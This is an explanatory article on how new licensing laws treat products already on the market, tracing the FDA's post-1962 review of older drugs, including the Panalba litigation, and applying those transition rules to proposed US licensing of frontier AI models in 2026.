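# Grandfathering and retroactive review: how new licensing laws treat products already in use, from drugs to frontier AI models

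## What does a new licensing law do with products already on sale?

Many products need a government's permission before anyone may sell them. In the United States, a company cannot lawfully market a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, and comparable rules cover pesticides and aircraft. When each of these rules took effect, people were already selling and using products that had never gone through the new process. The law has to settle whether those products may still be sold and used, for how long and on what terms. Exempting them, permanently or until some stated event, is called grandfathering. The name comes from Southern US states that introduced new voting tests around 1900 and excused men whose forefathers had held the vote before Black men gained it.

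Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem. In 2026 members of Congress proposed laws that would require federal approval before the most capable AI models are released, but companies already had such models on the market. The transition rule that legislators write would determine whether a licensing law covers those models and whether a regulator could suspend them.

### What a regulator gets from a licence

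A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. An approval is a licence for one particular product, which a regulator grants after assessing evidence about it. US federal law uses "license" for both. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions, includes permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters and statutory exemptions in the term. According to USLegal's *licensing by administrative agencies*, "licensing" covers granting, renewing, amending, suspending and revoking a licence, as well as attaching conditions to it.

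Those powers put a regulator in a strong position. An applicant generally has to prove that it qualifies, USLegal notes, so the regulator can refuse a licence without proving that the product does harm. Once the product is on sale, the regulator can enforce the licence's conditions and suspend the licence if the licensee breaks them. If a product never needed a licence, its maker never had to prove that it qualified, and the regulator has no conditions to enforce or licence to suspend. A regulator worried about such a product must find authority elsewhere, perhaps in a general safety law, and will probably have to prove that the product is dangerous.

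A legislature can avoid this gap by creating a suspension power (legal authority to stop the sale or use of a product quickly, before a full hearing) that does not depend on any licence. The AI Kill Switch Act, a pending House bill that Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of certain AI systems after an incident, whether or not they are licensed. The federal definition of a licence also includes the words "statutory exemption", so an exemption that an agency administers may itself count as a licence, which the agency could then withdraw only through the procedures for licences. But a product that the new law leaves out of its definitions seems to hold no permission of any kind.

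The answer also depends heavily on what the licence covers. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides AI development into hardware, training and deployment, and argues that a legislature could license any of the three. In its worked example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, while OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. A training licence cannot affect a model that has already been trained, but a deployment licence can, because deployment continues for as long as people use the model.

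Smith also describes a deployment licence that depends on how the developer trained the model, which could be hard to get for an existing model. He recommends safety evaluations at regular intervals throughout training. If a law made those a condition of the licence, a developer that had not run them on an older model could not do so later. The legislature would have to accept a substitute, such as new tests of the finished model, or the model would be refused a licence for a reason that has little to do with how dangerous it is.

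A legislature could also license the company. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would do this with charters like those of national banks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority, and all would have to seek reapproval every ten years. The proposal is a framework and has not yet been introduced as a bill. It would cover existing models indirectly, because a company would need a charter to operate regardless of how old its products are.

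### Five transition rules

Any rule for existing products needs a cutoff date to separate them from new ones. The obvious choice is the day the law starts to apply, but legislators can pick another. Congress passed its main tobacco law in 2009 and set the cutoff at 15 February 2007, so a cigarette brand launched between the two dates counted as new.

A late cutoff gives developers a reason to release products before it arrives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, would not take effect for 18 months. If the cutoff fell at the end of that period, every model released in the meantime would count as existing.

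Once a legislature has fixed the date, it has roughly five options. The most generous is a permanent exemption. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which first required makers to show that new drugs were safe, exempted older drugs as long as their labels kept the same claims about the conditions of use.

An exemption until substantial modification lasts until the product changes enough for the law to treat it as new. Under the strict 2009 tobacco law, a cigarette on sale at the cutoff date is exempt, but any later modification makes it a new product that needs the FDA's authorisation. The line between this kind of exemption and a permanent one is blurry, because a maker could lose even the permanent exemption in the 1938 drug clause by rewriting a label.

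Under a deemed licence, the law treats an existing product as licensed without prior assessment. In the retroactive review that follows, the regulator assesses existing products against the new standard and can remove those that fail. Congress took this course in 1962 for drugs that had passed a test of safety but never one of effectiveness. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* covers these drugs.

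An application deadline is the date by which the maker of an existing product must apply for approval to keep it on sale. US makers of e-cigarettes, for example, had until 9 September 2020 to file applications with the FDA.

Under an immediate ban, the product comes off sale when the law takes effect and returns only with approval. The nearest example in AI is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill mainly restricts future releases and development, but its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, so there could be a dispute over whether some released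 model already meets them.

| Transition rule | Who must act first | Who bears the burden of proof | Does the product stay on sale meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Nobody, unless the regulator uses another law | The regulator, usually, under that other law | Yes, indefinitely |
| Exemption until substantial modification | The maker, if it wants to change the product | The maker, for the changed version | The old version does; the changed one waits for approval |
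| Deemed licence, then review | The regulator | Depends on the statute; often the maker must supply the evidence | Yes, until the regulator withdraws the licence |
| Application deadline | The maker | The maker | Until the deadline; after it, only for makers that applied, if the law allows |
| Immediate ban | The maker | The maker | No |

The duty to act first and the burden of proof can fall on different parties. Under the 1962 rule, the FDA had to open the case, but it could end a drug's approval by finding that the drug lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. A manufacturer without good trials could therefore lose even if nobody had shown that the drug failed to work.

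Who benefits from delay also depends on the rule. With a deemed licence, the maker keeps selling until the regulator finishes its review, so if the regulator is understaffed, the licence becomes close to an exemption. An application deadline forces the maker to apply, but a backlog has much the same effect if products may stay on sale while applications are pending. Under an immediate ban, the maker loses sales and its customers go without the product until the regulator decides. Legislators can combine these rules to spread the burden of delay, for instance with a deemed licence that expires unless the maker applies for a full one.

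### Frontier models, hosted and open-weight

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn a user's input into text, images or computer code. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them by running huge amounts of data through the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

That standard changes every few months, so legislators look for something they can count. The FRONTIER Act, one of the main House bills, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same figure, which Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) writes out as 100 septillion. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by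 multiplying the model's parameters by the word fragments in its training data, then by six. By that estimate, a model with a trillion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion fragments.

According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, at US cloud prices. If an operator offers the system to others, the act would apply only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, instead relies on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

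Whether a law covers an existing model can depend on what the law measures. The number of operations used in training is fixed once training ends, but the FRONTIER Act also counts those used in any later substantial modification, so a model could start below the threshold and cross it after release. Under a revenue test, an old model can be covered one year and not the next. An agency can apply a capability test to a model of any age if it can get access to the model.

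Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model runs on servers its provider controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or another company's software. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Smith gives Meta's Llama models as an example and notes that people can modify them after downloading.

The provider of a hosted model can monitor its use and switch it off for every user, because every request passes through the provider's servers. The publisher of an open-weight model can take down its own copy, but copies on other people's machines will keep working. Drug withdrawals are a poor guide to withdrawing open-weight models, because model files don't run out or expire as a pharmacy's stock does.

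"On sale" is a slightly awkward term for AI models, because an open-weight model may be free and a developer may use a model internally for months before any customer sees it. An existing model is therefore best understood as one already on sale or in use when the new approval law starts to apply.

Modifications to AI models are harder to police than modifications to cigarettes. A provider can replace the hosted model behind a product without changing the product's name, so if an exemption lasted only until a substantial modification, someone would have to judge whether each update was substantial. People with no connection to the developer may modify an open-weight model, and the law would have to specify whether their versions are exempt and, if not, who is responsible for them.

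### The state of US law in December 2026

No US statute licensed frontier models as of December 2026. Jonathan Tam noted in autumn 2026, in *United States*, a Baker McKenzie survey of frontier AI requirements, that the federal proposals for audits, evaluations before deployment and shutdown mechanisms had not yet become law. Executive Order 14409 asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine new models before other trusted partners receive them, but participation is voluntary. The order disclaims "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*.

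The accord that leading AI companies signed with the president in September 2026 is also voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

In practice, the administration has been stricter than these documents suggest. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Hashim and colleagues go further, saying that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, developers face a kind of approval that no statute defines, so there is no cutoff date or transition rule.

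Several states regulate frontier developers without licensing them, so developers do not have to wait for permission to release a model. California requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report incidents. New York has similar requirements and a new oversight office, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Broadband Breakfast reports.

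The MONITOR Act is the bill closest to a true licensing law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require approval before an advanced model is released, according to Hashim and colleagues. Read literally, such a requirement leaves open what happens to models already released. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

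None of these bills is close to passage. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press story on WPXI from early December 2026, reported that Congress had no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but the president has resisted limits on the industry. Any bill still pending when the old Congress ends will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

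## How did the FDA review drugs approved before 1962?

In 1937 an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded with a 1938 law that required makers to show that a medicine was safe, but not that it worked. When Congress added that second requirement in 1962, about 4,000 drugs that had been shown only to be safe were still on the market, according to the FDA's set of history posters, *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. The agency spent more than two decades reviewing them.

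### From safety to effectiveness

The US *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) applied its safety test only to a "new drug", meaning one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for the uses on its label. A drug that gained that recognition through testing still counted as new until people had used it widely or for some time. The same definition exempted an older drug if it had ever been subject to the previous federal drug law, passed in 1906, and its labelling at that time "contained the same representations concerning the conditions of its use".

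Everyone else had to file a new drug application with evidence of safety. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, so a drug could reach the market without the agency actively approving it. The FDA did expect proof of effectiveness when a company offered a new treatment for a deadly disease that doctors could already treat, because it considered it unsafe to give such a patient a drug that didn't work.

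The 1962 reform began with hearings on the price of medicines, which Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959, but his price controls did not survive into the final law. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of severe birth defects around the world, changed the politics. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it in the US because the evidence of its safety was too weak. The disaster concerned safety, and the existing safety law had worked fairly well against the drug, but the most far-reaching part of the new statute dealt with effectiveness.

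Most of that statute, the *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962), took effect on 10 October 1962. It let the FDA approve a new drug only if there was "substantial evidence" that the drug would have the effect its label claimed. Congress defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", carried out by qualified experts, and it had to be good enough for such experts to conclude fairly and responsibly that the drug did what the label said. Neither a doctor's testimonial nor years of good sales would meet that definition. Congress also ended automatic approval and gave the FDA 180 days, or longer if the applicant agreed, to approve an application or offer the applicant a hearing.

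### The transition clauses

Congress had also added effectiveness to the definition of a new drug. The U.S. Supreme Court (1973) explained that, without some protection, selling almost all of the drugs already on the market would have broken the amended law unless experts generally recognised them as effective. Applications already on file would also have lapsed, because the FDA had not approved them under the new criteria. Congress dealt with this in section 107(c), which treats drugs that had an application differently from those that did not.

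If a drug's application was "effective" on the day before enactment, section 107(c)(2) deemed the application "approved" from 10 October 1962. Under section 107(c)(3)(A), the new effectiveness requirements for applications did not apply to the drug as long as its approval stood and the maker sold it solely for the uses in its approved labelling. The requirements did apply to any changed use, so the maker needed trials to add a new one, even if its request to the FDA was already pending on the day of enactment.

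The 1962 law gave the FDA a new ground for withdrawing an approval, a lack of substantial evidence that the drug worked. Under section 107(c)(3)(B), the FDA could not use this ground against the existing uses of a drug with a deemed licence until 10 October 1964, two years after enactment. The FDA could still act against an unsafe drug during this grace period, which ended early if the agency withdrew or suspended the approval for another reason.

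Even after the grace period, the FDA had to base a finding of ineffectiveness on "new information", weighed together with the evidence from the original approval. Read literally, this meant that the agency needed new information about each drug and could not withdraw one just because its original file contained no good trials. Section 107 also set no deadline for the FDA to start or finish reviewing existing drugs.

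Section 107(c)(4) contains the one lasting exemption. It applied to a drug that, on the day before enactment, was in commercial use or on sale in the United States, was not a "new drug" under the old definition, and was not covered by an effective application. The old definition, which did not mention effectiveness, continued to apply to such a drug, but only as long as the maker sold it solely for the uses on its label that day. This was a narrow class, because a maker that still held an approval for its drug in October 1962 could not use the clause. A later section covers products with no application on file.

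### How the panels rated the drugs

The grace period ended before any review began. In 1964 the FDA issued regulations that required makers to report whether they were still marketing their drugs as approved, and to send scientific data for any advertising claim that went beyond the approved label. The industry did not comply, and its trade association challenged the regulations in a Delaware court. That case was still pending in September 1970, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972). The 1972 ruling contains the fullest account of the review's early years.

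James Goddard, who became the FDA's commissioner in 1966, turned to outside experts. That summer the agency contracted with the National Academy of Sciences–National Research Council, a private institution that advises the government on science. *New Drugs* (1966), a notice published on 9 July in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, informed drug makers that the academy would help review the claims made for every drug cleared between 1938 and 10 October 1962.

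Drug makers had to send the FDA information on each approved drug, including references to studies of its effectiveness. The FDA described this as a chance for them to identify the best available evidence for their claims. After several extensions, the deadline was 1 July 1967, nearly three years after the grace period had ended. The panels assessed these submissions and did not run their own trials, which is probably the main reason they could work so fast.

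The review used 180 experts, in 30 panels of six. Each panel covered a category of disease, as Mintz (1969) reported in *FDA and Panalba*. Two of the panels reviewed about 300 heart and circulation products between them, according to an editorial called *Cardiovascular Drugs*. Some types of product went to more than one panel. For example, Mintz counted five panels that reviewed pills combining an antibiotic with another antibiotic or a sulfa drug in fixed proportions.

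The experts rated each claim on a drug's label separately, so a medicine labeled for both asthma and hay fever would get two ratings. The FDA counts about 16,000 claims for about 3,400 formulations, or nearly five per formulation and more than 500 per panel. The main ratings were "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" and "ineffective". According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Organized Collections*, a guide to its archives, the panels sent their reports to a central committee, which passed them to the FDA.

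The FDA received 2,824 reports between 11 October 1967 and 15 April 1969, fewer than the number of drugs because one report could cover several. The District Court counted about 3,700 drugs from 237 companies, somewhat more than the FDA's usual figure of 3,400. The two may have counted different strengths or dosage forms differently, but neither explains its method.

*Title 21* of the Code of Federal Regulations records that the academy's final report called the quality of both the evidence and the labelling claims poor. The same regulation says that the review's findings applied to more than 80 percent of the drugs then on the market. If the evidence was generally poor, many of the low ratings must have reflected missing trials more than trials that had gone badly, because nobody had required the makers to run good trials when these drugs were approved.

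### What the FDA did with a rating

The academy only advised, so its ratings had no legal force. In January 1968 the FDA began reviewing the reports and publishing its own conclusion on each in the Federal Register. It kept the academy's first three ratings but replaced "ineffective" with "lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness", which matched the statute's wording.

A maker whose drug fell short of "effective" then had time to supply better evidence. It had 12 months if the FDA had called the drug probably effective, six months if possibly effective, and 30 days if the drug lacked substantial evidence. The drug stayed on sale throughout. If the maker ran no studies, or its studies did not provide substantial evidence, the FDA was supposed to start withdrawing the approval by publishing a notice that offered the maker a hearing.

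The maker had another 30 days to request a hearing, and the request had to include an analysis of the data it would present. The FDA could refuse a hearing if those data were plainly insufficient. The next section covers the contested withdrawals, including that of the antibiotic combination Panalba.

Even after a favourable finding, the maker needed the FDA to approve a supplement to its original application, because the old approval covered only safety. The maker usually had to limit the label to the uses that the review had found effective and add any safety information the agency wanted. The FDA says the drug then had the same legal status as any drug approved for both safety and effectiveness. The deemed licence of 1962 therefore ended in full approval or withdrawal, at least for drugs whose cases the FDA finished.

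### Identical, related or similar products

The academy's panels reviewed only drugs that had gone through the FDA's application process, and many more had never done so. FDA's *Drugs for Human Use; Drug Efficacy Study Implementation* (2011), a notice closing some old cases, explains that between 1938 and 1962 the agency treated one company's approval as covering other companies' versions of the same or a similar drug, so those companies could sell their versions without applying. The FDA later estimated that there were five such products for every one with an approval. It gave that figure to a congressional committee in 2016, and Karst (2016) published it in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. On that estimate, the panels did not review about 17,000 products that were the same as or similar to the 3,400 drugs they did review.

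An FDA rule extends each finding about a reviewed drug to every "identical, related, or similar" product. Without it, patients could have gone on buying the same ineffective ingredient under another name. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Applicability of "new drug" or safety or effectiveness findings in drug efficacy...*, defines the group broadly to include other brands, strengths, dosage forms, salts and esters of the same active substance, as well as substances related to it in chemical structure or known pharmacological properties. In doubtful cases, the test is whether qualified experts would conclude that the finding also applies to the other product.

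The FDA acknowledges in the rule that it cannot list all the products each notice affects. It leaves makers and distributors to check their own products against the notices, and a company that is unsure can write to the agency for an opinion. The FDA reasoned that these companies had relied on somebody else's approval to enter the market, so they were bound by whatever happened to that approval. It also excluded them from the 1962 exemption, which was available only to a drug that no effective application "covered".

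In return, the maker of a related product received the same right as the original applicant to submit data and to request and take part in a hearing. A case could therefore continue after the original maker had lost interest. In June 1982 the FDA classified a group of cough, cold and allergy drugs as lacking substantial evidence for some of their uses. The hearing requests listed for that group in the FDA's 2011 notice came from three makers of related products. The last request remained open until February 2010, when a successor company withdrew it.

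Once the FDA had found a pre-1962 drug effective, each related product needed its own approval to stay on the market. Making every company repeat clinical trials to establish effectiveness again would have been wasteful and arguably unethical, so the FDA introduced the abbreviated new drug application, which let the maker of an identical product rely on the existing finding. Products that were only related or similar generally needed a full application. In 1984 Congress opened the abbreviated route to copies of drugs approved after 1962, and most generic medicines in the United States now reach the market that way.

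### American Public Health Association v. Veneman

By 1970 the academy had been finished for more than a year, but the FDA was far behind. The American Public Health Association and other plaintiffs sued the agency's leaders over the delay. By 1 December 1970, the FDA had published 1,188 of 2,771 reports, and its commissioner, Charles Edwards, expected to release the rest by July 1971. In February 1972 the agency told the court that it had still not evaluated 814 reports, including 327 it had sent back to the academy for a second look. It had also decided not to rate another 260 reports on medicines sold without prescription, because it was planning a separate programme for those.

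The plaintiffs objected above all to the extra 6 or 12 months. Under the statute, the Secretary of Health "shall" withdraw an approval on finding that substantial evidence is lacking, so the plaintiffs argued that the FDA had no right to announce such a conclusion and then wait. The agency replied that its announcements in the Federal Register were not "findings" in the legal sense, and that it could choose which cases to pursue and when. Its argument had some merit, because an agency with thousands of cases needs some freedom to set their order, and a maker might reasonably want time to run a trial that nobody had asked for when its drug was approved.

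Judge Bryant rejected it in August 1972. He reasoned that Congress had already considered the makers' need for time and given them two years, and that the FDA could not add more. He noted that the makers had known about the effectiveness requirement for at least four years when they received these extensions, and that they could present any evidence they had at a hearing. He also found that the FDA had failed to withdraw many drugs whose makers had missed the 30-day deadline for requesting a hearing. Once that deadline passed, the District Court held, withdrawal was a purely administrative duty, and the agency was breaking the law by not carrying it out.

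The plaintiffs lost on one point, their claim that the FDA should have suspended approvals more often. The 1962 law allows the Secretary to suspend an approval immediately, before any hearing, if a drug presents an "imminent hazard to the public health". Bryant thought the agency had perhaps been overcautious, but he called the decision "peculiarly one of judgment" and did not find that the FDA had abused its discretion. The courts were apparently much more willing to enforce deadlines and duties written into law than to tell a regulator when to treat something as an emergency.

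Bryant ruled that the FDA had to release the remaining reports and that the court should set a deadline for it to finish evaluating the drugs. The suit may have sped up the agency's work even before the ruling. Judging by figures given to the court, the agency completed about 34 reports a month from January 1968 to December 1970 and nearly 60 a month over the next 14 months, although the two counts may not be strictly comparable.

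The FDA published the resulting time limits for the phases of the programme in July 1972 and February 1973, but in December 1973 it temporarily exempted certain prescription drugs for coughs, colds and allergies so that it could wait for the panels reviewing similar non-prescription medicines. It did not begin to revoke the exemptions described in its 2011 notice until 1982, so they lasted more than four times as long as the grace period that Bryant had accused the agency of stretching.

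### The results by 1984

The panels found only 12 percent of the drugs effective for all their claims. By 1984, however, the FDA had found 2,225 of the drugs reviewed, about two-thirds, to be effective.

Most of the gap comes from what each figure counts. The 12 percent covers only drugs for which every claim passed. The FDA's reply in Karst shows that the 2,225 includes any drug with at least one effective use, even if it kept only one claim out of six. The panels rated about 40 percent of all claims as less than effective. If those failures had been spread at random, a drug with the average of nearly five claims would have had about a one in eleven chance of passing on all of them, close to the actual 12 percent. The figures are also 15 years apart, and in that time manufacturers submitted new data and the FDA helped design some of the missing trials.

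The usual breakdown for 1984 covers 3,443 products:

| Position in 1984 | Products | Share of all products | Share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective for at least one use | 2,225 | 64.6% | 67.9% |
| Not effective | 1,051 | 30.5% | 32.1% |
| Pending | 167 | 4.9% | – |

Some accounts contradict themselves by saying in one sentence that the FDA had completed "final action" on all 3,443 products by then and that 167 of them were still pending. Most likely, the whole programme covered 3,443 products and the FDA had reached a final decision on 3,276. That would fit the agency's statement that about one-third of the drugs were ineffective, since the 1,051 products found ineffective are 32 percent of 3,276. It fits less well with the claim on the FDA posters that the programme was 98 percent complete, because 3,276 is 95 percent of 3,443. The agency may have counted proceedings instead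 of products, or used figures from a slightly later date.

If the FDA decided on 3,276 products in the 16 years after January 1968, it averaged about 205 a year. Counted from the law's enactment in 1962, the average was about 150. The academy's panels had rated roughly 200 drugs a month. The comparison is a little unfair to the FDA, because a panel could give an opinion on thin evidence, whereas the agency had to wait for new trials and defend its decisions in hearings and in court. Once the panels had the data, they assessed more than 3,000 existing products in under two years, but the FDA took most of two decades to turn those assessments into binding decisions.

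Some of the 1,051 products found not effective were still on the market in 1984. The finding allowed the FDA to propose withdrawing a drug's approval, but the drug could stay on sale while a request for a hearing was open. Some makers dropped their products or changed the formula before the case ended. In other cases, the FDA rejected only some of a drug's uses, and the drug stayed on the market for the rest. A few of these proceedings were still open in 2026.

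A drug could keep its approval for years after the FDA found that it lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. In May 1982 the agency announced this finding for two cough medicines made by Pennwalt, Omni-Tuss and Tussionex, in a single notice. Pennwalt did not request a hearing for Omni-Tuss, and the FDA withdrew the drug's approval in June 1983. The company did request one for Tussionex, which kept its approval until April 1988, by which time the FDA had approved a reformulated version. The agency did not formally close the case on these two drugs and similar products until February 2011.

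## What did it take to remove a drug found ineffective?

The FDA could remove an ineffective drug fairly easily if nobody defended it. In December 1972, for example, it proposed withdrawing approval of several pills that combined a barbiturate sedative with another medicine. Some of the makers did not request a hearing, and the FDA withdrew approval of their pills in a Federal Register notice, *Certain Drugs Containing Amobarbital and Dioxyline Phosphate*.

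The maker of a popular drug had good reason to fight its removal. A lawyer for the drug industry's trade association called the dispute over Panalba, an antibiotic made by the Upjohn Company, "truly a test case". The FDA later applied the approach it developed in that dispute to other withdrawals.

### Panalba

Panalba was a fixed-ratio combination of tetracycline, an antibiotic that works against many infections, and novobiocin, one that works against far fewer. Upjohn began selling it in 1957. By 1969 the company claimed that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed it and had prescribed 750 million doses. Mintz put its US sales at $1.5 million a month in 1968. According to *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the Sixth Circuit federal appeals decision that ended the dispute, Panalba and six related products brought in more than $30 million a year, over 12 percent of Upjohn's pharmaceutical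 sales.

The FDA had approved Panalba in 1956 under special rules for antibiotics. According to *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*, another appeals court decision, antibiotics had to meet a standard of efficacy as well as safety even before 1962, and the FDA had to certify each batch. Panalba had therefore already passed an official test of effectiveness, unlike most drugs in the review, although Congress did not define such a test in terms of controlled trials until 1962.

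All 30 experts on the academy's five panels for antibiotic combinations agreed that products like Panalba should come off the market. They rated Panalba "ineffective as a fixed combination" because it worked no better than its components, tetracycline and novobiocin, did separately. Many patients who took it probably recovered, since tetracycline was a good antibiotic, but the experts objected that novobiocin exposed them to extra risk for no extra benefit.

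Herbert Ley, who became FDA commissioner in 1968, told a Senate subcommittee that about one in five patients who took novobiocin, an ingredient of Panalba, would have an allergic type of reaction, usually a rash. A smaller number suffered severe but temporary liver damage, and a few developed blood disorders, which accounted for 11 of the 12 deaths among Panalba users that Upjohn had reported. Bacteria also became resistant to novobiocin quickly. Panalba contained only half the usual dose, which an FDA medical officer concluded was enough to harm patients but too little to treat them effectively.

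He based that conclusion on Upjohn's own research. In March 1969 an FDA inspector searched the company's files and found controlled studies from 1960 and earlier that Upjohn had never submitted, although FDA regulations required it to. In one, a double-blind trial of 50 pneumonia patients, Panalba did no better than tetracycline alone. Others found that Panalba produced lower blood levels of each of its antibiotics than that antibiotic did when taken alone. Upjohn explained that "no valid conclusions could be drawn" from the studies. A trial of 50 people could have missed a modest benefit, but the 1962 law required Upjohn to show that the benefit existed.

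The FDA announced on 24 December 1968 that it planned to stop certifying Panalba and the related products. It gave Upjohn 30 days to send evidence, then another 120. Upjohn and Squibb, which sold a similar combination, used the time to ask doctors for letters of support. They collected almost 3,500, some of which repeated the companies' suggested wording. The FDA received ten letters supporting its plan. Upjohn told the agency that it had no new controlled studies and would need about two years to run one.

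On 1 May 1969 Ley told Upjohn that certification of Panalba would end. The company appealed over his head to Robert Finch, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare. On the morning of 9 May a department lawyer told the FDA that Finch wanted a hearing, which would have kept the drug on sale for months. An hour later, an investigator for a House subcommittee asked to see the FDA's files on antibiotic combinations. Mintz reported that Finch withdrew his instruction that afternoon, soon after learning that the files would reveal his involvement. Finch's defenders claimed that Upjohn had misled him into thinking the FDA had broken a promise to hold a hearing.

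Ley signed the order against Panalba the same day, and it was due to take effect in mid-June. Upjohn sued in Kalamazoo. On 10 July, Judge W. Wallace Kent ruled that the company had no automatic right to a hearing, but he barred the FDA from enforcing the order until 30 days after the agency had dealt with Upjohn's objections. The FDA rejected them on 9 August, heard the company's oral arguments four days later, and published its final order on 19 September. Upjohn then petitioned the Sixth Circuit, and the FDA agreed not to enforce the order while the court considered whether to suspend it.

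The court upheld the order on 3 March 1970. Time's *Clearing Out Old Medicines*, written eight years after the 1962 law, described Panalba as already off the market.

More than 14 months had passed since the FDA's announcement. If sales held up, Upjohn sold about $35 million worth of the seven products in that time. It lost every major legal argument, but the delay was probably worth far more than the company's legal fees.

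### How the FDA avoided thousands of hearings

The 1962 law let the government withdraw an approval only after "due notice and opportunity for hearing". Makers took this to mean a full evidentiary hearing, with witnesses and cross-examination. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the panels had found only 434 of about 4,000 drugs effective for every claimed use, so the FDA could have faced some 3,500 requests for hearings, which would have taken 67 years at one a week. Each case would also have meant reading an application that typically ran to about 30 volumes, a stack 10 to 12 feet high. Many makers would not have requested a hearing, but the makers of the most valuable drugs would have.

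The FDA published a regulation on 19 September 1969, together with the final Panalba order, that spelled out what Congress had meant by "adequate and well-controlled" studies. A study needed a clear objective, a way to confirm that the patients had the disease, and an unbiased method of assigning them to groups. It had to explain how the researchers recorded and analysed the results. It also had to compare the drug with a placebo, a treatment known to work, or the well-documented course of the disease in similar patients.

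Under the regulation, a maker could get a hearing only if it showed a reasonable likelihood that it could produce evidence from studies that met this definition. Otherwise, the FDA would refuse the hearing because there was no "genuine and substantial issue of fact" to decide. Courts similarly grant summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial, when the parties do not really disagree about any fact that matters.

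A federal court in Delaware blocked the regulation in January 1970 because the FDA had not given the industry notice and a chance to comment. The agency reissued it that May. The new version added a fourth kind of comparison, with patients who received no treatment, and let the FDA waive any of the criteria for a particular study. Uncontrolled studies could support a claim but not establish it alone, and isolated case reports did not count.

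Upjohn relied on 54 documents to meet the test, but the FDA found only three partially controlled studies in them. The rest included laboratory experiments, a study in mice and doctors' uncontrolled observations.

The FDA criticized in detail a bronchitis trial that compared tetracycline with Albamycin-T, another Upjohn combination of tetracycline and novobiocin. The trial enrolled 143 patients, but a key table covered only 123. In that table, nine of the 60 patients on the combination were having their first attack of bronchitis, compared with three of the 63 on tetracycline. A first attack probably responds better to treatment than a chronic infection, so this imbalance favored the combination.

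Refusing a hearing is easy to justify when a maker has no controlled study. The FDA could accept every document as genuine and still find that none met the legal standard, and cross-examining witnesses could not change what a study had measured. Refusal is harder to justify in the case of the bronchitis trial, because experts might reasonably disagree about how much an imbalance of six patients weakened it.

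### The objections to removal

Upjohn complained mainly that it never got to cross-examine the experts who had condemned its products. Its lawyer called them "faceless judges", because the academy kept their names secret until July 1969 to protect them from commercial pressure. Judge Kent had some sympathy with this complaint, and the Sixth Circuit called the question of a hearing the most difficult issue in the case. But it held that the FDA could demand proof of suitable studies before granting one. None of Upjohn's 54 documents met the standard, so the court saw nothing for a hearing to decide.

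Upjohn also argued that the FDA lacked the "new information" about Panalba that the statute required for a withdrawal. The court disagreed, citing the unanimous conclusion of the 30 experts and other material that had appeared since 1956. It quoted an earlier appeals court ruling that an agency may act on a thorough re-evaluation of existing evidence. This reading was very important to the rest of the review because most of the old drugs had no recent trials.

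The company thought 12 years of use by thousands of doctors should count as evidence. The court held that commercial success and acceptance by the profession were not enough by themselves. Patients recover from many common infections without treatment, so a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic and sees the patient improve learns little about whether the drug helped, and even less about whether a second antibiotic added anything.

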